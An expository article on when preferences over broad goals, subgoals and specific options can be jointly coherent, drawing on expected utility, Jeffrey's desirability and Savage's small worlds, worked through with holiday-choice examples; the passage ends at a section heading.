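# Consistency of preferences across the levels of a goal hierarchy

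## Preferences, utility and the levels of a goal hierarchy

A goal hierarchy arranges an agent's goals in levels, with broad goals at the top, narrower goals (subgoals) below them, and options, the most specific alternatives the agent considers, at the bottom. People, companies and planning programs organise their plans this way. An agent can have preferences at every level, ranking its broad goals, its subgoals and its options. Researchers in decision theory, social choice theory, economics and automated planning have each studied, usually under different names, part of the question of when one rational agent could hold all these rankings.

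Suppose a person choosing a holiday ranks "city" above "mountains" and "mountains" above "coast". She also ranks six particular trips, from best to worst: Vienna, the Dolomites, Crete, Milan, the Tatras, Brittany. She therefore prefers city to mountains but the Dolomites to Milan. The two rankings have no items in common, so they can't contradict each other unless some rule links the value of "city" to the values of Vienna and Milan. Even a very weak rule excludes some combinations. One such rule is that a broad goal is worth no more than the best option under it and no less than the worst. She would break this rule if she preferred city to mountains but ranked both mountain trips above both city trips. Her actual ranking does not break it, because the city trips and the mountain trips interleave.

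The six trips exclude one another, since she will take only one of them, but "city" and "coast" overlap because Barcelona is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes preferences over mutually exclusive alternatives from preferences over states of affairs that may overlap. A person who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that she prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. One way to settle the meaning is to derive preferences over overlapping states of affairs from preferences over exclusive alternatives. For any two states of affairs p and q, a function f picks out certain pairs of alternatives, and the agent counts as weakly preferring p to q if she weakly prefers the first member of every such pair to the second.

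Whether the holidaymaker's ranking of trips supports her ranking of goals then depends on f. If f picks every pairing of a city trip with a mountain trip, she has no preference between city and mountains in either direction, because she prefers the Dolomites to Milan and Vienna to the Dolomites. If f picks only the best trip of each kind, she prefers city.

### Utility and the four axioms

A preference is an agent's comparative evaluation, as when A prefers x to y. The standard notation is x ≽ y for weak preference (x is at least as good as y), x ≻ y for strict preference, and x ∼ y for indifference, which holds when x ≽ y and y ≽ x. A utility function u represents a ranking if it gives a higher number to x than to y exactly when the agent strictly prefers x to y. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has such a function, for instance the one that gives each option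 the number of options it is at least as good as. These counts are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so their squares would represent the same ranking.

Ordinal numbers do not settle what to do when outcomes are uncertain. The holidaymaker ranks Crete below the Dolomites and above Milan. Would she take Crete, or a coin toss between the Dolomites and Milan? Her ranking of the six trips contains no answer. Economists therefore ask for preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and impose four axioms on them. For any lotteries L, M and N:

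- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every p above 0 and up to 1. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

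John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that these conditions suffice for expected utility. In the version that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives for a finite set of outcomes Ω, a preference relation that satisfies all four has a utility function u on Ω such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where both sums run over the outcomes ω in Ω. Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent need not calculate anything or want "utility"; her preferences merely have the same pattern as those of someone who maximises that average. Every one of the axioms has its critics.

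The proof is constructive, and it can be illustrated with the holiday example. The best trip, Vienna, gets utility 1 and the worst, Brittany, gets utility 0. The utility of each trip in between is the chance of Vienna, with Brittany otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good as that trip. Continuity guarantees that there is such a chance. Suppose it is 0.8 for the Dolomites, 0.5 for Crete, 0.3 for Milan and 0.2 for the Tatras. By independence, she can replace each trip inside a lottery with its equivalent gamble on Vienna and Brittany. The coin toss between the Dolomites and Milan is then equivalent to a 0.55 chance of Vienna, and since Crete has utility 0.5, she should take the coin toss.

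The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was arbitrary. As Levine notes, u is unique only up to a change from u to au + b, where a is positive. With a = 50 and b = 20, the trips score 70, 60, 45, 35, 30 and 20, and every choice between lotteries stays the same. So do the ratios between differences. On either scale, the step from the Dolomites up to Vienna is two-fifths of the step from Milan up to the Dolomites. Utility in this sense is cardinal, like temperature. A rise of two degrees means the same anywhere on the Celsius scale, but the zero and the size of the degree are conventions.

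Scores from different levels of a hierarchy are usually not on the same scale, even when they look alike. Suppose the holidaymaker gives "city" 8 points and "mountains" 6, and separately gives Vienna 70 and the Dolomites 60. Nobody can compare the 8 with the 70, or the gap of 2 with the gap of 10, until two items have known values on both scales.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often do without complete preferences in everyday life. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. A person may also have a firm view on whether she prefers cities or mountains but no view on whether she prefers Milan or Crete. On reflection, she could fill some of these gaps in only one way and others in several ways, and she may never fill a few. While a gap remains, more than one utility function is compatible with the preferences she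 does have, which makes rankings at two levels easier to reconcile.

### What it is for a proposition to be a goal

Utility is assigned to outcomes, and many different outcomes can fit the description "city". Researchers on automated planning encountered this difference early because their programs worked from goals. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) contrasts a planner that succeeds if it satisfies a given goal with a decision-theoretic agent that has no explicit goals and measures success by a preference model. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) is still the most careful account of how goals relate to preferences.

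The simplest way to represent a single goal γ as a preference is to take two outcomes, γ and not-γ, and rank the first above the second. Any function with u(γ) greater than u(not-γ) represents this preference. Since utility is fixed only up to au + b with a > 0, all these functions are equivalent, and we can use 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with this utility maximises the probability of reaching the goal and is indifferent to everything else.

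Real outcomes differ in more than one respect, though. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it gets bananas vary in how long that takes, how good the bananas are and whether the monkey slips on a peel, and many of them are worse for it than many outcomes without bananas. The two-valued function gives every outcome with bananas the same value. For the holidaymaker, it would give Vienna and Milan the same value, and the corresponding function for "mountains" would give both cities zero. Neither function is her utility function.

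Their own definition keeps the comparison between γ and its negation but holds other things equal. It describes each outcome by whether γ is true and by a residual β that covers everything else. Then γ is a goal if, for every value of β, the agent weakly prefers the outcome with γ to the outcome without it, wherever both are possible. It is a strict goal if at least one of these preferences is strict. "City" is a goal for the holidaymaker if she never prefers a trip elsewhere to a city trip with the same price, weather and number of days. She may still prefer the Dolomites to Milan if the Dolomites are cheaper or Milan is hot in August. Reaching a goal need not raise expected utility, because whatever brings the goal about may also make other things worse.

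If a goal is something the agent prefers when other things are equal, then whether something counts as a goal can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle use three facts: I am wearing a raincoat, I am out in the rain, and my dog has no fleas. The agent wants the raincoat in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. Under this description, staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are goals, but neither wearing the raincoat nor going without it is one. If we replace the fact about rain with two others, "raincoat and no rain" and "no raincoat and no rain", then putting on or taking off the raincoat in dry weather changes both of them, so other things cannot stay equal. The only comparisons left are those in the rain, and wearing the raincoat becomes a goal even though the agent's preferences over outcomes have not changed. We can avoid this by stating the goal conditionally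 (a raincoat, given rain) or by using the deeper goal of being dry. Still, a ranking of goals can inherit the dependence on how outcomes are described.

Going from goals back to preferences loses information. Under Wellman and Doyle's rule, a set of goals ranks one outcome above another only if the two have the same residual and the first satisfies every goal that the second satisfies. With two goals, "city" and "cheap", there are four combinations, and the rule compares five of the six pairs. It does not compare an expensive city with a cheap place elsewhere, which is the pair that someone with both goals most needs help with. With ten goals there are 1,024 combinations, and the rule compares only about 11 per cent of the pairs. A full ranking also requires the relative strengths of the goals and how they interact.

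### Four senses of hierarchy, and joint coherence

An agent's rankings are jointly coherent when one utility function and one set of beliefs yield the rankings at every level. The meaning of "yield" depends on how one level is linked to the next. The link may be any of at least four relations, and each has its own test.

A broad goal may be linked to specific options by covering them, as "city" covers Vienna and Milan. The test is then whether a utility function on the trips, together with a rule for valuing each goal by the trips it covers (such as their maximum or average utility), can reproduce her rankings of both goals and trips. If the rule is an average, the test also involves her beliefs, because she needs probabilities for which city she would end up in.

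In other hierarchies the higher goals are criteria, and every criterion ranks all the options. Vienna ranks first on culture, the Dolomites on quiet, and the Tatras on cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of designs for a new building, which compete on cost, sustainability, aesthetics and fire safety. Rankings by one aspect are partial preferences, and the ranking all things considered is the total preference. Criteria can also have criteria above them. In the experiment reported in *Allocation of Importance in a Hierarchial Goal Structure*, people divided importance among four policies under each of three objectives, and among the objectives under one overall goal, and then judged proposals for a company's future. A weighted sum described their consistency fairly well, though not for every kind of judgment. Disagreement between criteria is no sign of incoherence,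 since people have several criteria precisely because these can rank the options differently. For preferences to be coherent, the total ranking must come from one utility function and stand in an acceptable relation to the partial rankings.

A subgoal can also be a step towards an end, as when the holidaymaker wants to be at the airport because she wants to be in Vienna. The economist Wichardt calls such steps instrumental goals and the ends terminal goals. In his account, instrumental goals make decisions simpler, but in some contexts they conflict with one another and lead to choices that look poor from outside. Whether preferences over steps agree with preferences over ends depends largely on beliefs. Suppose Vienna is worth 1 and a missed flight 0, and that a taxi reaches the airport in time with probability 0.95 and the bus with probability 0.80. If she prefers the bus, her ranking of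 steps agrees with her ranking of ends only if the fare she saves is worth more than 0.15 on the same scale, or if she has other beliefs about the bus. A step in a desirable plan may also be undesirable by itself. She may want a train ticket and a hotel room together, yet prefer having neither to having the ticket alone. Wellman and Doyle prove that the parts of a compound goal need not be goals themselves.

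Finally, the higher level may be an agent made up of other agents. A family that books one holiday acts as a unit, but each member has her own ranking of the trips. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit gives the examples of corporations with their departments and states with their citizens, calls the wholes superagents and the parts subagents, and wants a theory in which both are the same type of mathematical object. Taken literally, joint coherence fails as soon as two members rank the trips differently, because no single utility function yields both rankings. One can still test whether the family's own ranking comes from one utility function and one set of beliefs, and whether it respects the members, for instance by ranking Vienna above Crete whenever all of them do. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) use a different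 test, which members with conflicting rankings can still pass. They model each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, combine the distributions into one, and check whether every member's expected welfare is at least as high under the combined distribution as under that member's own.

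## Valuing a goal by the options beneath it

When a goal covers several options, its value to an agent depends on which one the agent will end up with. Suppose a second traveller is choosing between a city holiday and a mountain holiday. She gives Vienna a utility of 10, the Dolomites 7, the Tatras 6 and Milan 2.

If she will pick the trip herself, a goal is worth as much as the best trip it covers, because that is the trip she will take. City is then worth 10 and mountains 7. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives this rule for any set F of acts open to a person. The value of the set is

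v(F) = sup E(f),

the least upper bound of the expected utilities of the acts f in F. With finitely many acts this is simply the largest of the expected utilities. With infinitely many there may be no best act. If the acts are worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on without end, the set has the value 1, although no act in it is worth 1.

Now suppose her employer is giving trips away and lets the staff name only the kind of trip. She can't pick Vienna any more, so she has to weight each trip by its probability. If the two trips of each kind are equally likely, a city trip is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and a mountain trip is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5, so she should ask for mountains.

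Her opposite rankings of the goals are coherent. Her utilities for the trips and her beliefs about the employer were the same both times, but in one case she compared two sets of trips to choose from and in the other two lotteries. She would be incoherent if she preferred mountains while free to book Vienna, or if she asked the employer for a city trip while believing that Vienna and Milan were equally likely. A city trip would be the right request if she believed that Vienna's probability p among the city trips was above 0.5625, because the value of a city trip, 2 + 8p, would then exceed 6.5.

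The average equals the maximum when the agent is certain of picking the best option. If she is sure she would choose Vienna, then p = 1 and the average is 10. Partial control gives values in between. If she has promised her brother the last word on any city trip, and believes with probability m that he will insist on Milan, then City is worth 10 − 8m. This is less than the 7 she can secure in the mountains when m is above 0.375.

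The value of mountains also depends on when she picks the trip. Suppose the Dolomites are worth 15 in sunshine and −1 in rain, with equal chances, so that their expected utility is still 7. The values of the other trips do not depend on the weather. If she must book today, mountains are worth 7. If she can wait for a reliable forecast, she will go to the Dolomites if the forecast is sun and to the Tatras if it is rain, so mountains are worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 6 = 10.5, which is more than Vienna. The mountain trips are the same in both cases, but she has more information when she chooses after the forecast.

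### Jeffrey's desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out the general form of the average rule in the 1960s. In his theory, utilities, which he called desirabilities, belong to propositions, which may be as broad as "I take a city trip" or as narrow as "I take the night train to Vienna on 3 May". Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the formula with a picnic that may take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. If you like Alder and Buckeye equally, learning that the picnic will be in one of the two should please you as much as learning that it will be in Alder. Utilities therefore do not add up as probabilities do. If you prefer Alder to Buckeye, the utility of "Alder or Buckeye" should lie between the utilities of the two, and closer to Alder's the less likely you think Buckeye is.

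Jeffrey's axiom fixes the exact point. If A and B cannot both be true, and their disjunction has a probability above zero, then

U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B).

The bar means "given that". The condition matters because without it every improbable proposition would have a utility near zero. Suppose our traveller expects to spend the summer on the coast and gives Vienna and Milan a probability of 0.05 each. Weighting by these unconditional probabilities would make "city" worth only 0.6, just because a city trip is unlikely. Given a city trip, each has a probability of 0.5, and "city" is worth 6 as before.

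For a goal A that can come about in several mutually exclusive ways S₁, ..., Sₙ, the same rule takes the form

U(A) = Σ U(A and Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ | A).

We can divide "city" by destination, by weather or by both. Suppose the traveller has these beliefs and utilities:

| City trip | Probability, given a city trip | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, dry | 0.3 | 12 |
| Vienna, wet | 0.2 | 7 |
| Milan, dry | 0.1 | 6 |
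| Milan, wet | 0.4 | 1 |

Averaging within each destination gives 10 for Vienna and 2 for Milan, each with probability 0.5, so city is worth 6. Averaging within each kind of weather gives 10.5 for a dry trip, with probability 0.4, and 3 for a wet one, with probability 0.6, so city is again worth 4.2 + 1.8 = 6.

The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* lists this invariance first among the properties of his desirability function. It holds because the probability of each group cancels out. The utility of "A and Sᵢ" is the sum of utility times probability over all the detailed cases in which both are true, divided by P(A and Sᵢ). Its weight in the average is P(A and Sᵢ) divided by P(A). Multiplying the two cancels P(A and Sᵢ) and leaves that sum divided by P(A). When we add up the groups, each detailed case under A is counted exactly once, however we group the cases.

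A hierarchy can therefore have any number of levels. If the traveller gives city a probability of 0.4 and mountains 0.6, then "city or mountains" is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 6.5 = 6.3. Calculating directly from the four trips, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, also gives 6.3. Under some other rules for uncertain outcomes, a goal's value depends on how it is divided. For example, a cautious agent might value a goal at the midpoint between its expected utility and its worst case. City is then worth 4 when she divides it by destination, 4.5 when she divides it by weather, and 3.5 when she uses all four rows of the table. Her ranking of goals could therefore depend on how finely she describes them.

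We can also use the formula to work out what the traveller must believe for her two levels to agree, given the cardinal value she puts on a goal. If she says that being sent on a city trip would be worth 9 to her, then her probability for Vienna given a city trip must be (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.875, and we can ask her whether she believes that. If she says it would be worth 11, no probability fits, because neither option is worth more than 10.

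Because the weights are probabilities, new information can change how an agent ranks goals without changing how she ranks fully described outcomes. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* gives the basic case. If you prefer A to B and find out that A is the more likely of the two, the desirability of "A or B" goes up. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates the part of an agent's utilities that depends on her beliefs from the part that does not. A "concern" is a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about, and the utilities of the concerns make up her intrinsic utility function. Any intrinsic utility function can be combined with any beliefs, and the two together determine the utility of every broader proposition.

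The book's example is a person with two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired. She assigns a utility of 5 to being admired without pain, 1 to being admired in pain, 0 to having neither, and −5 to pain without admiration. Whether or not she is admired, she is better off without pain, so freedom from pain is a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense. But suppose she thinks that people in pain are admired with probability 0.9 and people without pain with probability 0.05. Then "pain" has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 and "no pain" has a utility of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so she would be gladder to learn that she will be in pain than that she won't.

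*Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains that philosophers often call the theory evidentialist because a proposition's desirability is naturally read as its value as a sign of good or bad results. She has a reason to choose pain if it brings about admiration, but most people would say she has none if the two merely tend to occur together. In that case, how she ranks the two propositions as news is a poor guide to which she should bring about. The same caution applies when an agent uses desirabilities to decide which broad goal to pursue.

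### Savage's small worlds

In Savage's theory, which is older than Jeffrey's, states of the world have probabilities, consequences have utilities, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In principle, a person faces a single "grand" decision about how to live, and the description of each consequence includes everything that matters to them. In practice, people isolate small decisions, and Savage asks when this is justified.

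His example is Jones, who has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep the money. All three options offer uncertain enjoyments, though we would normally treat them as definite. The convertible is fragile, and worth buying only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm region he hopes for. He would want the cash if someone in his family fell ill, but would prefer almost any durable goods to cash if he feared inflation. Each apparent consequence in the small decision is an act with an uncertain outcome in the grand one. "Coast" and "city" are related to the trips beneath them in the same way.

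Savage builds a small world by grouping the detailed states of the grand world into coarser ones and treating certain grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, as consequences. If preferences in the small world satisfy his postulates, he calls it a pseudo-microcosm. It is a real microcosm only if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world. The probabilities may not agree, but the utilities always do, because the expected utility of each coarse consequence can serve as its utility in the small world. Savage found this agreement of utilities somewhat surprising.

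To see why, take two prizes g and h, of which h is better, and a ticket that pays h if an event B occurs and g otherwise. The ticket is worth E(g) + P(B) × E(h − g | B). Someone who treats the prizes as having fixed values will read this as E(g) + Q(B) × E(h − g), where Q is the probability that the small world seems to give to B. Setting the two equal gives Savage's formula:

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

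Suppose a trip to Crete is worth 9 to the traveller if her sister gets leave and can come along, and 3 if not. Staying at home is worth 0 either way. She thinks her sister has an even chance of getting leave, so Crete is worth 6 on average. A ticket that gives her the trip only if her sister gets leave is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to her, the same as a 75 per cent chance of Crete in a raffle. An observer who treats "Crete" as a prize with a single value would conclude that she gives her sister a 0.75 chance of leave, when she gives her 0.5. A planner who knows the true probability and the average value would value the ticket at 0.5 × 6 = 3, and would wrongly advise her to swap it for a sure prize worth 3.5.

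Two states are enough to show how the formula works, but Savage's full set of postulates requires infinitely many. His own counterexample satisfies all the postulates. The grand-world states are the points (x, y) of a unit square, all equally likely, and the small world records only x. The prizes are zero and some multiples of one positive function h(x, y). The small-world probability density at x is then the average of h along the vertical line through x, divided by its average over the whole square. With h = x + ½, the left half of the square gets a probability of 0.375, although it covers half the area.

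The two sets of probabilities agree if, for all prizes f and f′ and every coarse event B of positive probability,

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′).

In words, the difference in worth between two prizes must not depend on which coarse event occurs, though the worth of each prize may. If home is worth 4 when the sister has leave and −2 when she has none, Crete is better than home by 5 in both cases, and Q is 0.5. If a small world satisfies the postulates, it is enough for one pair of prizes with unequal expected worth to meet the condition.

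Savage was uneasy about this condition because a person can hardly check it without describing the grand world that the small one was supposed to replace. Two prizes that each have the same worth in every grand-world state would meet it automatically, but he admitted, after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, that using the notion of such a prize already means taking the grand world "pretty seriously". He thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real one, but he saw his lack of a usable test as a reason for caution. He was confident that the condition holds in one kind of case, a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum, where the number drawn affects a person's life only through the prizes.

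Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, takes the lottery as the model for the whole theory. He holds that people construct their small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences in them, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. On this view, an agent whose coarse and fine analyses disagree has two such arguments and must judge which comparison, if either, is more convincing. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a limited agent's picture of the world, which grows as they become aware of more, is an adequate small world for a given decision.

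Jeffrey's formula avoids the distortion because it assigns separate values to "Crete, and the sister has leave" and "Crete, and she has none", so the ticket comes out at 4.5. It also allows the agent to have probabilities for her own choices, which we needed to treat the maximum as a special case of the average. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* criticises Savage's framework for excluding such probabilities, and for making the agent rank acts she considers impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss. One drawback of Jeffrey's theory is that, as *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains, an agent's preferences do not uniquely determine her probabilities. When two levels seem to disagree, an observer may therefore be unable to tell from preferences alone which beliefs lie behind them.

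### When a mismatch is a conflict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a set of preference relations conflict-free if no two of them rank a pair of alternatives in strictly opposite ways. To apply this definition to goals and trips, we first have to derive a ranking of goals from the trips. A mismatch after this step may not mean that the preferences are inconsistent.

One cause is a change of belief. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who wants to be invited to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that the beer is free. Suppose, for illustration, that an evening at home is worth 0, an ordinary party 4, a party with free beer 8, a party with Bob −3, and a party with both 2. If the probability that Bob attends is 0.2 and the probability of free beer is independently 0.1, an invitation is worth about 3.0. The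 news about Bob lowers its value to −2.5, and the news about the beer raises it to 2. Her ranking of the party and home has reversed twice, although none of the five utilities has changed. Someone who compared her earlier goals with her later choices might mistake this for an inconsistency.

A change in who controls the choice has a similar effect, as when the traveller can book for herself one year and depends on her employer the next. She should report both her ranking of goals and how each goal will lead to an option.

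An incomplete description can also be responsible. In the same book, Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue mug, picks the red one more or less arbitrarily, and shortly afterwards turns down £1 to swap it for the blue one. No utility function fits both choices if the outcomes are just "red mug" and "blue mug", but one does if "giving up a mug I own" is part of the outcome. Descriptions of goals tend to leave out more than descriptions of options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a flat-hunter who would love to have 200 m² but would not be glad to hear that her next flat has 200 m², since a flat of that size is probably expensive and far out. "Large flat" may rank high as a feature, with cost and location held fixed, but low as a piece of news.

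A fuller description can also make the maximum rule fail. In an example the book takes from Amartya Sen, a man chooses the medium slice of cake when there are a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when there is no large one. His choices make sense if he cares about not taking the biggest slice on offer. But then the value of a medium slice to him depends on which other slices are available, so utilities fixed in advance can't determine the value of a set of slices.

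If we can always add detail to the outcomes, we can explain away any mismatch. So a new detail should have some support other than the mismatch it removes. Emily's reluctance to give up what she owns has such support, because many people show the same tendency in other settings.

Any inconsistency that remains once beliefs, control and descriptions are fixed is a real conflict. How much of it we can detect from rankings alone depends on the rule for valuing a goal. If the agent will pick the option herself, preferring city to mountains requires the best city trip to beat the best mountain trip, whatever her beliefs. If she will not pick, and we know nothing of her beliefs, it requires only that the best city trip beat the worst mountain trip, since she may consider those two the likely ones. An agent who preferred coast to mountains, with coast trips worth 5 and 4 and mountain trips worth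 7 and 6, would be inconsistent under either rule and any beliefs. How often this happens depends partly on how many options each goal covers.

### Measuring the disagreement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat disagreement between levels as a matter of degree, whereas the discussion so far has treated two levels as either agreeing or not. They divide a person's preferences into four layers (short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values) and worry that AI systems that adapt to their users may set these layers against each other. In their example of a conflict, someone works for a higher income to support a family, until the work itself begins to harm the family.

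They write D for the degree to which the layers recommend incompatible actions or orderings at a given time. They sum D over the course of an interaction, discounting later periods by a factor γ, and count an AI system's policy as admissible only if the total stays below a tolerance ε. They offer several ways to calculate D and say the choice should depend on how one represents the layers. All of these methods compare layers over the same alternatives.

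If we trust only the order of the items in each layer, we can use Kendall's τ, which is based on the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It does not reflect the size of a difference in utility or its place in the ranking. Suppose one layer ranks the trips Vienna, Dolomites, Tatras, Milan. A second layer that swaps the Dolomites and the Tatras disagrees with it on one pair out of six, and so does a third layer that swaps Vienna and the Dolomites, so both have the same τ. But the traveller's utilities for the Dolomites and the Tatras differ by 1, while those for Vienna and the Dolomites differ by 3, and only the swap of Vienna and the Dolomites changes where she would go.

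For layers with cardinal utilities, Kanwal and Tran suggest normalising the utility vectors and measuring the distance between them. The result depends on how we normalise and which options we include. Suppose one layer assigns Vienna, the Dolomites, the Tatras and Milan utilities of 10, 7, 6 and 2, while another assigns them 6, 10, 7 and 2. If we rescale each layer so that its worst option is 0 and its best is 1, the straight-line distance between them is about 0.64. If we add a disastrous trip with a utility of −90 in both layers, the distance drops to about 0.05, although the utilities of the original four trips haven't changed. Rescaling also hides how much is at stake in each layer, because a mild whim and a deep commitment end up with the same range.

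A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, applies to layers that yield probabilities of action. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical ones to 1 bit for distributions with no option in common. The probabilities are commonly derived with the softmax function, which makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(u/T), where u is its utility and T, the "temperature", governs how closely choices follow utility. If one layer values Vienna at 10 and the Dolomites at 7, and another reverses the two numbers, the divergence is about 0.72 bits at T = 1 and about 0.02 bits at T = 10. Without evidence for a particular temperature, the result therefore largely depends on which one the analyst chooses. At a very low temperature, even layers whose utilities for the two trips differ only slightly can have a divergence close to 1 bit.

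When layers endorse long plans, one can compare the distributions over whole courses of events that those plans lead to. This detects conflicts that develop over many steps, but it can exaggerate differences about means. A layer that favours the train to Vienna and a layer that favours the plane produce courses of events that never coincide, so they may get the highest possible disagreement score even if neither cares much how she travels. Errors in forecasting what each plan will lead to can also look like disagreement.

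Since these distances are symmetric, they do not indicate which layer should change. A person could reduce D to zero by changing her job to suit her family or by caring less about her family. For the overworked parent, Kanwal and Tran suggest revising the instrumental goal, which is a judgment about the layers that cannot be derived from D. A high score also does not establish that there is a conflict. If one layer ranks "city" and "mountains" by the maximum and another by the average, Kendall's τ will show complete disagreement on the only pair, even though both rankings come from the same four utilities.

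## How the number of options at each level affects agreement

A utility function over two goals contains no more information than their order. The holidaymaker who gave "city" 8 points and "mountains" 6 could have given them 1 and 0, because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. With three goals, we can again set the best at 1 and the worst at 0, but the relative position of the middle goal depends on her preferences, and rescaling can't change it. In general, a utility function over m goals, at least two of which differ in value, has m − 2 free parameters. Each parameter adds one more way for preferences over the goals to conflict with preferences over the options beneath them.

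### Counting with known beliefs

Simple counting from the definition of joint coherence shows how fast the room for agreement shrinks, though no published theorem supports this argument. An agent's utilities for her options, her beliefs, and the way each goal will lead to an option together determine the value of every goal. For the traveller who depends on her employer, mountains are worth 6.5 and city 6. Suppose the coast is worth 4. On a scale where mountains are 1 and the coast is 0, city is at (6 − 4)/(6.5 − 4) = 0.8. If she states utilities for the three goals, they agree with her utilities for the options only if they put city at 0.8 on this scale.

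Suppose she makes up her stated utilities by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each goal, independently and at random. With two goals, the numbers agree with her options with probability 1/2, since only their order matters. With three or more goals, the probability is 0, because at least one number has to equal an exact value in a continuous range.

Exact agreement may be too strict a test, so suppose we accept any position for city between 0.75 and 0.85. Random utilities rank mountains first and the coast last with probability 1/6. City's utility is then equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so it lands in the accepted range with probability 0.1. Random utilities therefore pass with probability 1/60. With the same tolerance, the probability is 1/1,200 for four goals and 1/20,000 for five, provided that no intermediate goal's accepted range extends past the top or bottom.

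If a person states only a strict order of m goals, a random order agrees with the options with probability 1/m!, which is 1/2 for two goals, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. In a hierarchy with two goals at the top, three below them and four below those, independent random orders at all three levels agree with probability 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/24 = 1/288. If all nine goals were at one level, the probability would be only 1/362,880, because a single order compares all 36 pairs of goals. Ranking each level separately leaves out comparisons between levels, so it covers only 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 pairs.

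These figures are the share of conceivable combinations that joint coherence excludes. They don't predict how often people are incoherent, because people don't rank their goals at random. Someone who ranks cities above mountains was probably thinking of Vienna, so her two rankings have a common cause and should agree much more often than random ones. A common cause can also produce regular disagreement, for example if she judges each goal by its most famous trip but will most likely get a less famous one.

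The figures are more useful for judging how much evidence a passed test provides. An agent whose goals had nothing to do with her options would still pass a test with two goals half the time. If an agent's rankings of two, three and four goals all agree with her options, the odds that the levels are connected rather than independent rise by a factor of up to 288.

None of these calculations uses the number of options at the bottom. Once we know the utilities and the beliefs, a goal has a single value whether it covers two trips or a thousand.

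### Leaving the beliefs open

The number of options starts to matter when we do not know the agent's beliefs. A goal's value may then lie anywhere between the utilities of its worst and its best option, depending on which one she expects. As long as no option falls under two goals, her beliefs about one goal do not restrict her beliefs about another, so each value can move within its own range. (If "city" and "coast" both cover Barcelona, the probabilities are linked, and the ranges overstate her freedom.)

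A preference between goals, such as city over mountains, is impossible only if every city trip ranks below every mountain trip. If an agent has one trip of each kind and ranks them at random, this happens half the time. With two trips of each kind, the chance is one in six, because the city trips can occupy six equally likely pairs of places in the ranking, and only the bottom pair rules the preference out. With three of each kind, the chance is one in twenty.

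For longer orders it is enough to test each pair in this way. If all the pairs pass, we can go down the order and give each goal a value just below the value of the goal before it, or just below its own best option if that is lower. Counting the rankings that pass gives the chance that some beliefs will support an order of goals chosen in advance:

| Number of goals | One option each | Two options each | Three options each |
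|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 3 | 17% | 63% | 87% |
| 4 | 4% | 45% | 79% |

Agreement is easier with more options at the lower level and harder with more goals at the upper level. Extra options help only by widening the range of values under each goal. A hundred mountain trips worth between 6 and 7 leave no more room for agreement than two trips worth exactly 6 and 7, but adding one very bad or very good trip can reconcile rankings that seemed to conflict. In a random ranking, extra options tend to widen the range, which is why the percentages rise from left to right.

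A middle level can rule out many of the values that the options alone would allow for a broader goal. The traveller's city trips are worth 10 and 2 and her mountain trips 7 and 6, so the options alone would allow the broader goal "city or mountains" to be worth anything from 2 to 10. If she also values city at 6 and mountains at 6.5, the broader goal must be worth between 6 and 6.5, however likely she thinks she is to take each kind of trip.

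### Three goals at a time

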